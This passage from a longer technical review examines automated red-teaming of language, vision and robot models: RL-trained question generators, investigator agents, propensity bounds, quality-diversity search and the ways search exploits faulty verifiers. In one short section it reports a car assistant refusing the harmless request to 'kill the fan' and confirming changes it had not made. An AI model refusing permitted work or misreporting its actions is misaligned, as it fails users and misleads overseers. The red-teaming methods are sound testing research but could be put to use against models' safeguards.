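where π is the generator in training and π_old is the version that wrote the outputs. The algorithm then maximises the average, over all tokens and outputs, of

min(*r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2, making a token in a good output more likely stops raising the objective once the generator has become 1.2 times as likely to write it. The last term penalizes the generator for drifting from the starting model, π_ref. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

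The paper by Jain and colleagues inverts the ratio, putting π_old in the numerator. As written, the formula would make successful questions less likely. The inversion is presumably a misprint, since the failure rate rose during training.

The drift penalty helps keep the questions in ordinary language, but it is a weak safeguard against undesired behaviour. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue that such a penalty can fail when the reward differs even rarely from what the designers want. For example, suppose the starting model would write a certain flawed question one time in 1,000, and training leads the generator to write it every time. The divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. With β at 0.01, the penalty is about 0.07, and GRPO's averaging over tokens makes it smaller still. If the verifier wrongly gives the question a reward of 1, the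 reward far exceeds the penalty.

### Training on 1,000 photographs

In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues used the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, as both generator and target. The verifier, Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking, wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. The photographs were 1,000 random images from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. The generator wrote both questions about a photograph in one output, so the second could depend on the first.

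The reward for a question is

*R* = λ₁ × (*d*₁ + *d*₂) × *V* × (1 − *C*) − λ₂ × (1 − *V*).

As before, *V* is 1 for a valid question and *C* is 1 for a correct answer. The terms *d*₁ and *d*₂ reward variety. To find *d*₁, the system compares the new question with those about the same photograph that the target has already failed, and subtracts the highest similarity in meaning from 1, where a similarity of 1 means identical. The term *d*₂ is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of recorded questions, across all photographs, that begin with the same two words. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between finding failures and avoiding invalid questions.

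In an invented example, the generator asks about a photograph of a kitchen, "How many mugs hang to the left of the window?" The nearest earlier failure on this photograph has a similarity of 0.7, so *d*₁ is 0.3. Four recorded questions begin with "How many", so *d*₂ is 0.2. With both weights set to 1, the reward is 0.5 if the question is valid and the target gets it wrong, and 0 if the target answers correctly. If a curtain hides some of the mugs and the verifier rejects the question, the reward is −1. If the target got the question wrong and the generator asked it again, the reward for a second wrong answer would be only about 0.17, because *d*₁ would fall to 0 and *d*₂ to 1/6.

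Jain and colleagues compared this method with five others. The simplest was to prompt the untrained generator. The second, ConMe, was the strongest prompting method, and it showed an untrained generator the target's first answers before asking for more questions. The third, supervised fine-tuning, trained the generator to imitate questions from existing tests of known weaknesses. The fourth, expert iteration, ran for five rounds, each time training the generator to imitate its own valid questions that the target had failed. The fifth combined fine-tuning on the existing tests with reinforcement learning.

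Gemini 3 Flash, which played no part in the training, judged the results. The last column of the table is the product of the two measured rates, expressed as the number of valid failures per 100 questions written.

| Method | Valid questions | Failure rate on valid questions | Valid failures per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 83.73% | 32.20% | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning on existing tests | 83.86% | 37.02% | 31.0 |
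| Expert iteration | 88.37% | 38.36% | 33.9 |
| ConMe | 76.63% | 39.89% | 30.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.44% | 47.58% | 39.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 86.70% | 50.73% | 44.0 |

Of the methods without reinforcement learning, ConMe has the highest failure rate, but it also produces the largest number of invalid questions, so expert iteration finds more usable failures. Reinforcement learning beats both by a clear margin. GRPO trains the generator to avoid questions that didn't work, which expert iteration never uses. Removing the variety terms raised the failure rate further, so they can't explain the improvement. Fine-tuning the generator first probably helped by giving it better questions to start from.

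In the experiment, removing the penalty for invalid questions lowered the share of valid questions from 83.44% to 75.82%. The failure rate on valid questions hardly changed; it was 47.58% with the penalty and 47.47% without it. Without the penalty, the generator can sometimes earn more reward by using wording that risks making a question invalid. Suppose, leaving the variety terms aside, that plain questions are always valid and the target fails 40% of them, while convoluted questions are valid 70% of the time and the target fails 60% of the valid ones. The average reward is then 0.40 for plain questions and 0.42 for convoluted ones. A penalty of 1 for each invalid question lowers the average for convoluted questions to 0.12 and leaves the average for plain questions at 0.40.

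The questions grew longer and less direct as training went on. Early questions were about the number or type of a named object. Later ones described objects by their position or texture, for example as a "surface sprinkled with granular elements". One was about the traffic light directly to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator learned to test several skills at once. But some of these questions would also make a person hesitate, and compass directions are an odd way to describe positions in a photograph, so a failure may come from the wording as much as from a weakness in vision.

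The paper describes only one set of photographs, so the results show that training helps the generator find more failures in a given collection, but not how well the trained generator would do with new images.

### Larger generators and targets

Jain and colleagues also varied the sizes of the models. The table gives the failure rates on valid questions, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Target | 3B generator, reinforcement learning | 7B generator, reinforcement learning | 3B generator, expert iteration | 7B generator, expert iteration |
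|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.58% | 51.33% | 38.36% | 40.69% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.55% | 54.25% | 28.73% | 31.46% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.37% | 38.97% | 23.67% | 26.76% |

The larger generator found more failures in every case. With reinforcement learning, its advantage was greatest against the strongest target, where using the larger generator raised the failure rate by about a third, compared with 8% against the weakest. This fits the evidence from *Ask-E* that strong targets are the hardest to write questions for.

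The paper also reports that failure rates fall consistently as the target gets larger. The one exception in its results is that the 7B generator trained by reinforcement learning caused more failures in the 7B target than in the 3B one. The drop for the 8B target is large in every column, but that model also belongs to a newer generation, so its size may not be the main reason. The results for the 8B target don't support the claim that reinforcement learning's advantage over expert iteration grows as targets improve, because the gap was widest for the 7B target with both generators.

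### When almost every reward is zero

The generator had enough failures to learn from in this study because the target failed about a third of its valid questions before training. At that rate, about 95% of groups of eight questions would contain at least one failure. If the target failed only one question in 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups would. In a group without failures, every valid question would earn 0, so every advantage would be 0 and the generator would learn nothing about how to cause a failure. A penalty for invalid questions would still provide a training signal, but by itself it would only teach the generator to write safe, well-formed questions that the target answers correctly.

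The verifier's mistakes also do more harm when real failures are rare. If one question in a group of eight gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, that question has an advantage of 2.65, which strongly trains the generator to write more like it. If the target really fails one question in 1,000 and the verifier wrongly reports a failure on one in 100, about ten out of eleven rewarded questions are false alarms.

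If a failure appears in one reply out of 100,000, finding it by simply running more tests takes 100,000 replies on average. A score that showed how close each reply came to failing would help, but Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *PosteriorBench* that most unwanted behaviours don't provide one and that someone would have to design it for each behaviour. For example, checking a reply for slurs shows only whether it contains one.

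### Investigator agents

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a tester with access to the target's probabilities can calculate how likely a particular reply is without waiting for it to appear. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) used this to train generators in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. They fix a reply *y* in advance, and the generator, which they call an investigator, has to write a prompt *x* that produces it. The reward is log *p*(*y* | *x*), the logarithm of the probability that the target gives exactly that reply. A prompt that gives *y* a probability of one in 100,000 gets a higher reward than one that gives it a probability of one in ten million, even though *y* would almost certainly not appear in a hundred ordinary tests of either prompt.

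The main test of the method used Llama-3.1 8B as both investigator and target, and training had three stages:

1. The researchers took a million passages of web text, let the target continue each one, and trained the investigator to work backwards from the continuation to the passage. Running the target forwards is easy, so this produces training examples cheaply.
2. The investigator wrote five prompts for each of 25,000 new continuations. The researchers compared prompts in pairs and used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better prompt in each pair more likely. DPO takes into account which prompt won but, unlike GRPO, not by how much.
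3. They repeated the second stage with a changed reward, log *p*(*y* | *x*) − λ log *p*_prev(*x* | *y*). The new term lowers the reward for prompts that the investigators from earlier rounds would be likely to write.

The third stage, a version of the Frank–Wolfe optimisation method, addresses a shortcut. An investigator can make the target write "over the lazy dog" by supplying the start of the well-known sentence about the quick brown fox, or by writing "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog". In some DPO runs, the investigator came to use the second method for almost everything, which works but shows only that the target can repeat text.

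On 4,096 further continuations, DPO raised the average reward from −1.229 to −0.922 (closer to 0 is better) but reduced the entropy of the prompts, a measure of their variety, from 0.897 to 0.400. Combining the investigators from four rounds of the Frank–Wolfe method raised the entropy to 1.432 and lowered the average reward to −1.150. However, the best of several prompts scored −0.528, compared with −0.621 for DPO alone, so the more varied set is better for a tester who can try several prompts and keep the best one.

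Most failures have no single wording, so the researchers extended the method to replies that meet a written description. One investigator writes such a reply, and another looks for a prompt that makes the target give it. Training a single investigator directly on the verifier's score worked much worse. In one experiment, the descriptions were common misconceptions, such as the belief that matadors wave red capes because the colour angers bulls. With 25 attempts per misconception, the investigators succeeded on 81.7% of the misconceptions after the first stage of training, 83.7% after DPO and 85.2% with the full method. Pooling 75 attempts from three rounds raised the success rate to 93%.

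The first stage, which uses no reward, therefore accounts for most of the success. The figures may also be too high, because Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct was both the target and the verifier and so evaluated its own replies. One successful prompt was a dramatic first-person account of a vampire bite, and the target described the transformation in the same style. The verifier classified this reply as support for the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, but many readers would call it fiction.

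### The propensity bound

The probability of one exact reply can be a poor guide to how often a failure occurs, because a target might express the same mistake in thousands of ways, each very unlikely. Transluce, the nonprofit lab behind much of the investigator work, addressed this in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (June 2025) with a score called the propensity bound. According to the summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the score gives a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's replies meet a written description. The lab used it as the reward for generators that wrote realistic prompts for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains that the ordinary reward was too sparse for very rare behaviours, so the lab drew replies from a separate "proposal model" to get a smoother reward.

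The idea is to let a model that fails often supply the failures, then correct for how unlikely they are to come from the target. Xun and colleagues give a formula for yes-or-no behaviours that they credit to the same report, and it appears to be the simplest case of the bound. Let *h* be the share of the proposal model's replies that show the failure. For each failing reply, let *p* be its probability under the target and *q* its probability under the proposal model. Then

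log(target's failure rate) ≥ log *h* + average of (log *p* − log *q*) over the failing replies.

In the arithmetic example, suppose a newer target nearly always converts decimal hours correctly. The proposal model could be a copy of the target instructed to misread 2.25 hours as 2 hours and 25 minutes. The generator writes two prompts, a bare conversion and a messy timesheet, and the proposal model makes the mistake in half of its replies to each.

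| Prompt | How much less likely a typical wrong reply is under the target | Lower limit on the target's failure rate | Reward (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare conversion | 40,000 times | 1 in 80,000 | −11.3 |
| Messy timesheet | 4,000 times | 1 in 8,000 | −9.0 |

If the true rates are close to these limits, a hundred ordinary replies to each prompt would probably contain no mistakes, so a pass-or-fail reward would be 0 for both. The bound gives the timesheet prompt a higher reward, which lets the generator learn from the difference.

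The lower bound can be far below the true rate. The gap between the two sides of the formula is the KL divergence between the proposal model's failures and the target's own. In one PosteriorBench task, a small model had to explain the phrase "get sandbagged", and the rare behaviour was using a particular swear word, which it did in about one reply in 18,000. The best system prompt written by a language model gave a gap of 25.2, which would put the bound about 88 billion times below the true rate. Fine-tuning the model on real examples reduced the gap to 4.3, which would put the bound about 74 times too low, but this took 3.7 million model runs.

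A loose bound can still be useful for choosing between proposals. When Xun and colleagues compared four ways of selecting system prompts, a version of this score that corrects for small samples worked best. The user's prompt stayed the same in that comparison, so the true failure rate was constant and only the gap between it and the bound varied. When a generator searches for new prompts, both can change. Its reward can rise because the new prompt makes the target more likely to fail, or because the proposal model is better at imitating the target's failures on that prompt. A tester therefore needs to sample replies from the target itself before reporting a failure.

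Both the bound and the investigators' reward require the target's probability of giving a reply that the tester chooses. Testers can get this probability from open-weight models, but not from many commercial services. The reward in the image-question study requires only the target's answers.

### Whether training is worth the cost

Training pays off only if the generator then writes enough tests. Suppose the extra cost of training would have paid for *T* more tests with the untrained generator. If the untrained generator finds a valid failure in a share *f*₀ of its tests and the trained one in a share *f*₁, the trained generator catches up after

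*T* × *f*₀ / (*f*₁ − *f*₀)

tests. With the shares from the image-question study, 27.0% and 39.7%, that is about 2.1 × *T*. If training costs as much as 10,000 tests, the trained generator has to write about 21,000 more before it comes out ahead. Failures found during training would shorten the wait.

Under the formula, training looks most worthwhile when untrained generators almost never succeed, because *f*₀ is then close to 0. But training also has the fewest successes to learn from in those cases. The PosteriorBench results show this problem on a related task, in which each method had to produce a chosen rare behaviour in reply to a fixed prompt, in ways typical of the model. Across 21 such tasks, methods based on instructions improved little after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning on real examples needed about a million runs to match them and then kept improving. With few runs, the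 training methods mostly produced the behaviour in less than 10% of replies. None of the more elaborate training methods from earlier research was more efficient than plain fine-tuning, usually because they found too few examples of the rarest behaviours.

Transluce has also found many failures by searching for prompts directly. In *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), one approach used access to the target's internals to evolve prompts towards a chosen behaviour, while another generated prompts in bulk and tested them. Together they found more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. When the researchers sampled many replies to these prompts, some behaviours appeared in about 1% of replies and others in nearly all of them. A failure can therefore be rare in ordinary use but common in replies to a particular prompt. In such cases, testing more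 prompts may be a better use of the budget than training a generator to detect tiny changes in probability.

A trained generator is easier to reuse when the goals change but the target stays the same. An investigator that has learned from thousands of goals can write 25 prompts for a new goal without another search, so the same training serves every goal. A generator trained like the one in the image-question study is more specialised, because its rewards came from one target's mistakes on one set of photographs. If developers fix those mistakes, the generator may need more training to find others. An untrained generator can switch to a new target as soon as the search clears its record.

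Errors are also harder to undo after training. Li and colleagues found that too many rounds of DPO could make their investigators sharply worse, so testers need to save earlier versions and compare them. Mistakes in the verifier cause a more lasting problem. In the WeirdChat project, people reviewing the search results found that an early version of one judge counted putting ice on the skin as self-harm. Chowdhury and colleagues revised the judge's instructions over several rounds until its verdicts consistently matched human labels. With an untrained generator, testers can rescore the saved replies and delete the false failures. But a generator trained on the faulty verdicts would go on writing prompts about ice packs until someone retrained it or restored an earlier version.

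## Why searches repeat one kind of failure, and what widens them

A search that maximises the failure rate isn't rewarded for varying its tests. Suppose the arithmetic generator can use eleven question templates, and the target fails 70% of questions from the first and 50% from each of the other ten. If a share *w*ᵢ of the questions comes from template *i*, which has failure rate *f*ᵢ, the expected failure rate is Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ. This is a weighted average, so it is highest when every question comes from the first template. With 110 questions, that policy finds 77 failures on average, while asking ten questions from each template finds 57. But if each template exposes a different weakness, the 77 failures reveal only one weakness, while the 57 reveal eleven.

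The drift penalty used in reinforcement learning softens this effect. If the generator starts with equal shares and the penalty has weight β, the best share for each template is proportional to e^(*f*ᵢ/β).

| Penalty weight β | Share of questions from the first template | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 58% |
| 0.05 | 85% | 67% |
| 0.02 | 99.95% | 70% |

The penalty preserves whatever variety the starting model had, but it doesn't reward the generator for finding anything new.

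Perez and colleagues ran into this problem in 2022. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. A classifier judged whether its replies were offensive. Before any reinforcement learning, a generator based on the same model wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies. The researchers then trained the generator by reinforcement learning with penalties of different strengths. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the questions drew offensive replies, but 78% contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

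The reward probably encouraged this. It was −log(1 − *r*), where *r* is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a reply is offensive. The reward is 4.6 for a reply with *r* = 0.99 but only 0.7 for one with *r* = 0.5, so a question that reliably produces clear failures gets a much higher reward than one that produces borderline cases. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and difficult as those written by paid human testers. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the trade-off between success and variety to overfitting in reinforcement learning. To address this, it first generates a varied list of goals and then writes inputs for each one.

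### Accepting a lower failure rate

Jain and colleagues measured the trade-off by removing parts of their image-question generator's reward. The table shows the effect of changing the reward's two variety terms, which concern a question's meaning and its opening words. Question-type diversity is the entropy of the questions' first two words, so it rises when the openings are more varied. The third column is the failure rate multiplied by the share of valid questions.

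| Variety terms | Failure rate | Valid failures per 100 questions | Question-type diversity | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.70% | 59.8 | 0.16 | 108 |
| Meaning only | 56.54% | 49.3 | 0.19 | 118 |
| Meaning and first word | 63.98% | 56.0 | 0.16 | 113 |
| Meaning and first two words | 47.58% | 39.7 | 0.53 | 126 |
| Meaning and first three words | 45.62% | 38.6 | 0.45 | 109 |
| Meaning and first four words | 53.82% | 46.3 | 0.32 | 108 |

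The full reward, in the fourth row, finds a third fewer failures than the reward without the variety terms. That loss is easiest to justify by comparison with the untrained generator, which had a failure rate of 32.20% and tested 109 skills. Training without the variety terms doubled the failure rate but tested no more skills, while training with them raised the failure rate by about half and added 17 skills. The average failure rate within each skill also rose, from 33.38% to 48.27%, so the improvement did not come from just a few skills where the target model was very weak.

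The jump in question-type diversity from 0.16 to 0.53 is less decisive evidence than it seems. The full reward and the diversity measure both count the first two words, so the researchers trained the generator on nearly the same quantity they then measured. The number of skills is a more independent check, but a skill counts if more than 20 questions require it, whether or not the target fails them. This number therefore measures the breadth of the testing, not the number of failure modes.

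The variety terms also changed what the generator asked about during training, because they reduce the reward for each kind of failure the more often it appears. Questions about estimating quantities were common early and then declined, while questions about identity and anomalies appeared late. Questions about spatial relations stayed common throughout. The generators trained by reinforcement learning covered 11 skills that no other method did, including damage detection and the comparison of parts, and the target failed about half of those questions. They missed six skills that other methods covered, on which the target's average failure rate was about 28%. These lists depend on how the researchers grouped the questions. User-interface recognition is among the six missed skills, yet the paper elsewhere reports a 56.6% failure rate on that skill for the same trained generator and target.

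The variety term in the third row of the table failed when it counted only the first word, because the generator could swap "What" for "How" and keep asking essentially the same question. The term's formula suggests another reason. An opening that already appears in *n* recorded questions earns a reward of 1/(1 + *n*), and English questions begin with only a handful of words. After 1,000 questions spread evenly over five first words, each earns about 0.005, so switching between them gains almost nothing. There are many more two-word openings, so the generator can still find rare ones that earn high rewards.

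Defining a question's opening as its first four words made the questions more repetitive again. Jain and colleagues think this definition is so specific that it gives the generator too sparse a signal. The definition may also make variety too easy to achieve, since "How many mugs hang" and "How many plates are" would count as different openings.

Both terms compare the text of the questions. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) divides the usual diversity measures into those based on overlapping words and those based on distance between sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Neither kind shows whether two failures have the same cause. "Convert 2.25 hours to minutes" and "How long is a 3.4-hour flight in minutes?" share few words, but a target that misreads decimals will fail both for the same reason. The paper proposes rewarding variety in the goals of the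 tests instead.

### Keeping the best candidate of each kind

*Quality-diversity search* defines the kinds of test first and looks for a good example of each. A widely used version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. It stores candidates in a grid, called an archive, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored candidate at random.
2. Change it to make a new one.
3. Score the new candidate and determine which cell of the grid it belongs to.
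4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the candidate already there.

*DéjàQ* (2026) uses this method to evolve varied, solvable problems for training a language model. In a failure search, the score is the target's failure rate. An invented grid for the arithmetic example might look like this after a few rounds:

| | Bare question | Short story |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.9 | 0.6 |
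| Percentages | 0.3 | Empty |

Suppose the search rewrites the story about a 2.25-hour shift to ask how many minutes remain after a 20% cut. The target fails this question half the time. An ordinary search would rank the bare time question higher because it scores 0.9, but this search keeps the new question because it fills the empty cell. It would discard a new bare time question that scored 0.7, because that cell already holds a better one.

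The total score is the sum of the best score in each cell. If each of the eleven templates had its own cell, using only the first would give a total of 0.7, and using all of them would give 5.7. The grid also lets the search build on a mediocre candidate. The shift story was not the best time question, but it led to a new kind of percentage question.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to language-model prompts. Most of the work concerned harmful requests, but one experiment searched for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B answered incorrectly. It sorted questions into a grid by topic (ten in all), question word (such as "who" or "when") and length. The search first chose a destination cell, favouring cells with low scores. A language model then rewrote a stored question to fit that cell, changing one feature at a time. A judge compared the 7B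 model's answer with one from the 70B version.

The researchers compared this search with a version that wrote every question from scratch.

| Measure | Rewriting stored questions | Writing from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness score | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Share of cells filled | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Self-BLEU (word overlap between questions; lower is more varied) | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The version without rewriting had particular trouble filling the cells for short questions. Since both versions used the grid, the comparison is evidence for building on stored questions, not for the grid. A filled cell doesn't always contain a failure, because the search stores the best attempt even if the target answered it correctly.

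A search can fill a grid without finding many different failures. In the experiments on harmful requests, the categories overlapped, so one effective prompt could occupy many cells with only small changes. Samvelyan and colleagues prevented this by discarding the roughly 24% of rewrites that shared too much wording with their parent prompt. Without the filter, the share of prompts that produced unsafe replies rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU, a measure of how similar the prompts are to each other, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Near-identical prompts that work in every category reveal a weakness that has little to do with the categories, but a developer who looked only at the full grid might count that weakness dozens of times.

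### Wording styles for robot instructions

A robot may push a Coke can when told to "push coke can" and fail when the same request is worded differently. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) searched for instructions that make robots fail, without using a grid. Their method, ERT, shows a vision-language model a picture of the scene and earlier instructions that caused failures. The model writes five sets of new instructions, and ERT tests the robot on the set whose embeddings differ most from one another.

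Q-DIG, the method in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026), keeps this selection step and adds a grid with one cell for each of eight wording styles, such as uncommon vocabulary, casual speech and unnecessary adverbs. To fill the cell for adverbs, it might turn "Grab that soda can, buddy!" into "Carefully grab that soda can, buddy!" The robot then attempts the task several times, and a language model judges which style the new instruction really has, so that an instruction doesn't enter a cell just because the generator was told to write in that style.

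The score is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the robot's success rate. It is highest when the robot succeeds half the time and 0 when it always fails, which discourages instructions that no longer describe the task. But a mild weakness and a severe one can get the same score. Srikanth and colleagues rescale the score to run from 0 to 1, and in an example grid for putting a bowl on a cabinet, the instruction with adverbs scored 0.64, which could mean the robot failed 20% of the time or 80%.

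The researchers compared Q-DIG with ERT and with simple rephrasing on two sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO-Goal and SimplerEnv. Style coverage is the share of the eight styles that appeared in each method's instructions.

| Measure | Rephrasing | ERT | Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word diversity, LIBERO-Goal | 0.963 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Word diversity, SimplerEnv | 0.928 | 0.936 | 0.946 |
| Style coverage, LIBERO-Goal | 0.363 | 0.325 | 0.972 |
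| Style coverage, SimplerEnv | 0.388 | 0.325 | 0.913 |

The methods were almost equal in word diversity, but Q-DIG covered seven or eight styles and the others about three. A search can therefore use widely varied wording and still stay within a few styles. The comparison favors Q-DIG, though, because only Q-DIG was told to cover these eight styles. It shows that a grid search fills the categories it is given, but it doesn't show whether ERT found kinds of failure outside those styles.

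Two other results depend less on the grid. Q-DIG's instructions were also more varied in meaning, as measured by sentence embeddings. When 40 people ranked instructions from most to least human-like, Q-DIG had an average rank of 1.67, ahead of rephrasing at 2.10 and ERT at 2.24. Robot trials are slow, so the main experiments ran for only three to twelve rounds and show little about how the methods would compare in a long search.

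### A grid based on the robot's own activations

Q-DEG, the search over robot scenes by Zhao and colleagues, groups scenes by the robot model's internal activity instead of by named categories. When the robot first sees a scene, the system records the activity in the last layer of the model before it chooses an action, which gives between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, depending on the model. Principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions in which data vary most, reduces these to two numbers that determine the scene's cell in a 100-by-100 grid. Scenes that look different to a person but produce similar activity therefore compete for the same cell.

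The budget of 800 scenes can fill at most 8% of the cells, so the grid can't come close to a complete map of the model's failures. It mainly steers the optimiser towards unexplored regions and provides restart points for when the optimiser stops improving.

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with a search that used the same optimiser, CMA-ES, but optimised only for a high failure rate. They counted scenes in which the robot both failed and succeeded at least once. For two of the three robot models, the two methods found similar numbers of these scenes, but those from the failure-only search clustered around a few arrangements. For the strongest model, π0.5, Q-DEG found more scenes as well as more varied ones. This differs from the image-question study, where searching for variety reduced the number of failures found. The likely reason is that failures of π0.5 are harder to find, and a search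 that stays near the first few it finds soon stops finding new ones.

The researchers measured variety with DINOv2, an image model that the search did not use. Q-DEG therefore had no direct way to optimise the measure, which makes this result stronger than the style coverage in the Q-DIG study.

### More kinds of failure, but fewer failures

The largest comparison is in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, the September 2026 follow-up to STELLAR. It covers five applications: a test of harmful requests, two navigation assistants and two assistants that control car functions such as windows and lights. The new search keeps STELLAR's goal and adds a second, which is to write requests far in meaning from earlier failures. It also replaces the weakest requests in each round with new ones. In the greedy version, it draws several random candidates for each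 replacement and keeps the one furthest from the earlier failures.

To measure variety, the researchers pooled the failures from all methods and grouped together those with similar requests and replies. They then drew equally large samples from each method and counted the groups in each sample. The table gives averages across the language models tested, for the four applications with complete failure counts.

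| Application | Failures: STELLAR | Failures: greedy version | Failures: random | Groups covered: STELLAR | Groups covered: greedy version | Groups covered: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 207 | 120 | 77 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Car control, open-source | 90 | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |

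The greedy version covered more groups than STELLAR in every row but found 25% to 44% fewer failures. For BMW's car-control assistant, all three methods covered 95% or 96% of the groups.

The greedy version found more failures than random sampling and covered as many groups, an average of 78% across the five applications. Its advantage over STELLAR is harder to judge. The study compared samples of equal size, which show how varied a typical set of failures is, but a tester would keep every failure found in two hours. STELLAR's 196 failures on the BMW navigation assistant might together cover as many groups as the greedy version's 147, but the study does not report that comparison.

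A single failure mode can also span several groups. A BMW expert reviewed groups of failures from the car-control assistant running on GPT-5, and the researchers merged related groups on the expert's advice, leaving six types. In the most common type, the assistant ignored part of a request. In another, it confirmed changes it had not made.

### Who chooses the axes

The rarest of the six types was refusing a harmless request. One user asked the assistant to turn off a light, shut down the climate control and "kill the fan", and the assistant replied that it could not answer. The researchers suspect that it mistook "kill" for malicious language. They and BMW's experts had chosen the search's features, including slang, after looking at how people talk to such systems. Without slang as a feature, the search would have found this failure only by chance.

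Every method in this section depends on a similar choice. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are fixed in advance. Srikanth and colleagues took five of their eight styles from earlier work and added three after noticing which instructions made robots fail. That is a sensible way to extend a grid, but it biases the search towards failures that someone has already seen.

Axes taken from the target's activations avoid this bias, but they have drawbacks. The two numbers in Q-DEG capture only about half of the variation in the activations, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the rest may contain information relevant to the task. The axes also have no names, so a developer who finds many failures in one corner of the grid still has to look through the scenes to work out what they have in common. People still chose the 25 settings that the search could change, so it could not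 discover failures caused by anything else, such as a person walking past the robot.

Each added axis multiplies the number of cells a search has to cover. Three axes with ten values each give 1,000 cells, and six give a million. The follow-up to STELLAR ran about 900 tests per search, while its navigation tests had more than 11 million combinations of features. Rewarding distance from earlier failures doesn't require a cell for every combination, but which requests count as different then depends on an embedding model.

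A grid can also discard failures within a cell. In the arithmetic example, misreading decimal hours and losing track of intervals past midnight are both failures on time questions. If the target model fails 90% of the first type of question and 60% of the second, a cell for bare time questions keeps only the first. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest storing several prompts in each cell. A search can also save every failure in a separate list, as the follow-up to STELLAR does.

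Perez and colleagues point out that the generator also limits the search, because a language model writes more about some topics and groups of people than others and may rarely produce some kinds of question. They generated hundreds of thousands of questions to reach the less common kinds. They also advise testers to examine small groups of failures as well as large ones, because a failure that is rare among generated questions may be common among real users.

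## How optimising a fixed score goes wrong

Every score contains some error. A few reference answers are wrong, the verifier misjudges some replies, and a handful of runs gives only a rough failure rate. If testers choose inputs without looking at the scores, these errors affect a fairly steady share of the results. But a search keeps inputs because they scored high, so it collects those whose scores are too high, and their share grows as the search goes on.

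Optimising a fixed score can go wrong in three ways. The search can exploit the verifier's mistakes, write tests that pass every check but are unfair or pointless, or select inputs that scored well by luck. A defence against one often does nothing to prevent the others.

### Exploiting the verifier's mistakes

Suppose a search can ask about unit conversions or medieval trade. For unit conversions, 1% of the reference answers are wrong, and the target errs on 15% of the sound questions. For medieval trade, 20% of the reference answers are wrong, but the target errs on only 5% of the sound questions. The earlier formula for wrong reference answers gives these results:

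| Topic | Recorded failures per 100 questions | Real failures per 100 questions | Share of recorded failures that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversions | 15.9 | 14.9 | 6% |
| Medieval trade | 24.0 | 4.0 | 83% |

The search will move to medieval trade, which raises the number of failures it records by half but cuts the number of real failures it finds by almost three quarters. An exploration bonus such as UCB1 can't prevent this, because it corrects only for small samples. The recorded failure rate for medieval trade really is 24%, so asking more questions makes the estimate of that rate more precise, and the search still chooses the wrong topic.

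The same thing can happen when people write the questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that leading models were meant to fail. The research organisation FutureHouse later audited 321 of its chemistry and biology questions and found that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) attributes the errors to the rule for selecting questions. As with ImageNet-Hard, keeping only the items that models fail also keeps many items with wrong official answers.

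A generator can also write more faulty questions as training continues. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to judge 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero, which takes the solver's most common answer as the reference. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. R-Zero also filters its questions by how consistently the solver answers them, which made the problem worse. Only 27.64% of the questions that passed the filter in the fifth round were valid. One likely reason is that the filter can count ambiguous questions as moderately difficult, as R-Zero's reward does.

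*VisPlay* (2025) reports a similar decline for questions about images, with the estimated accuracy of the reference answers falling from 72% to 61%. But in *D²Evo* (2026), the reference answers agreed more often with a stronger model's even as the questions became harder. That system builds its questions from existing ones, which may have kept them sound.

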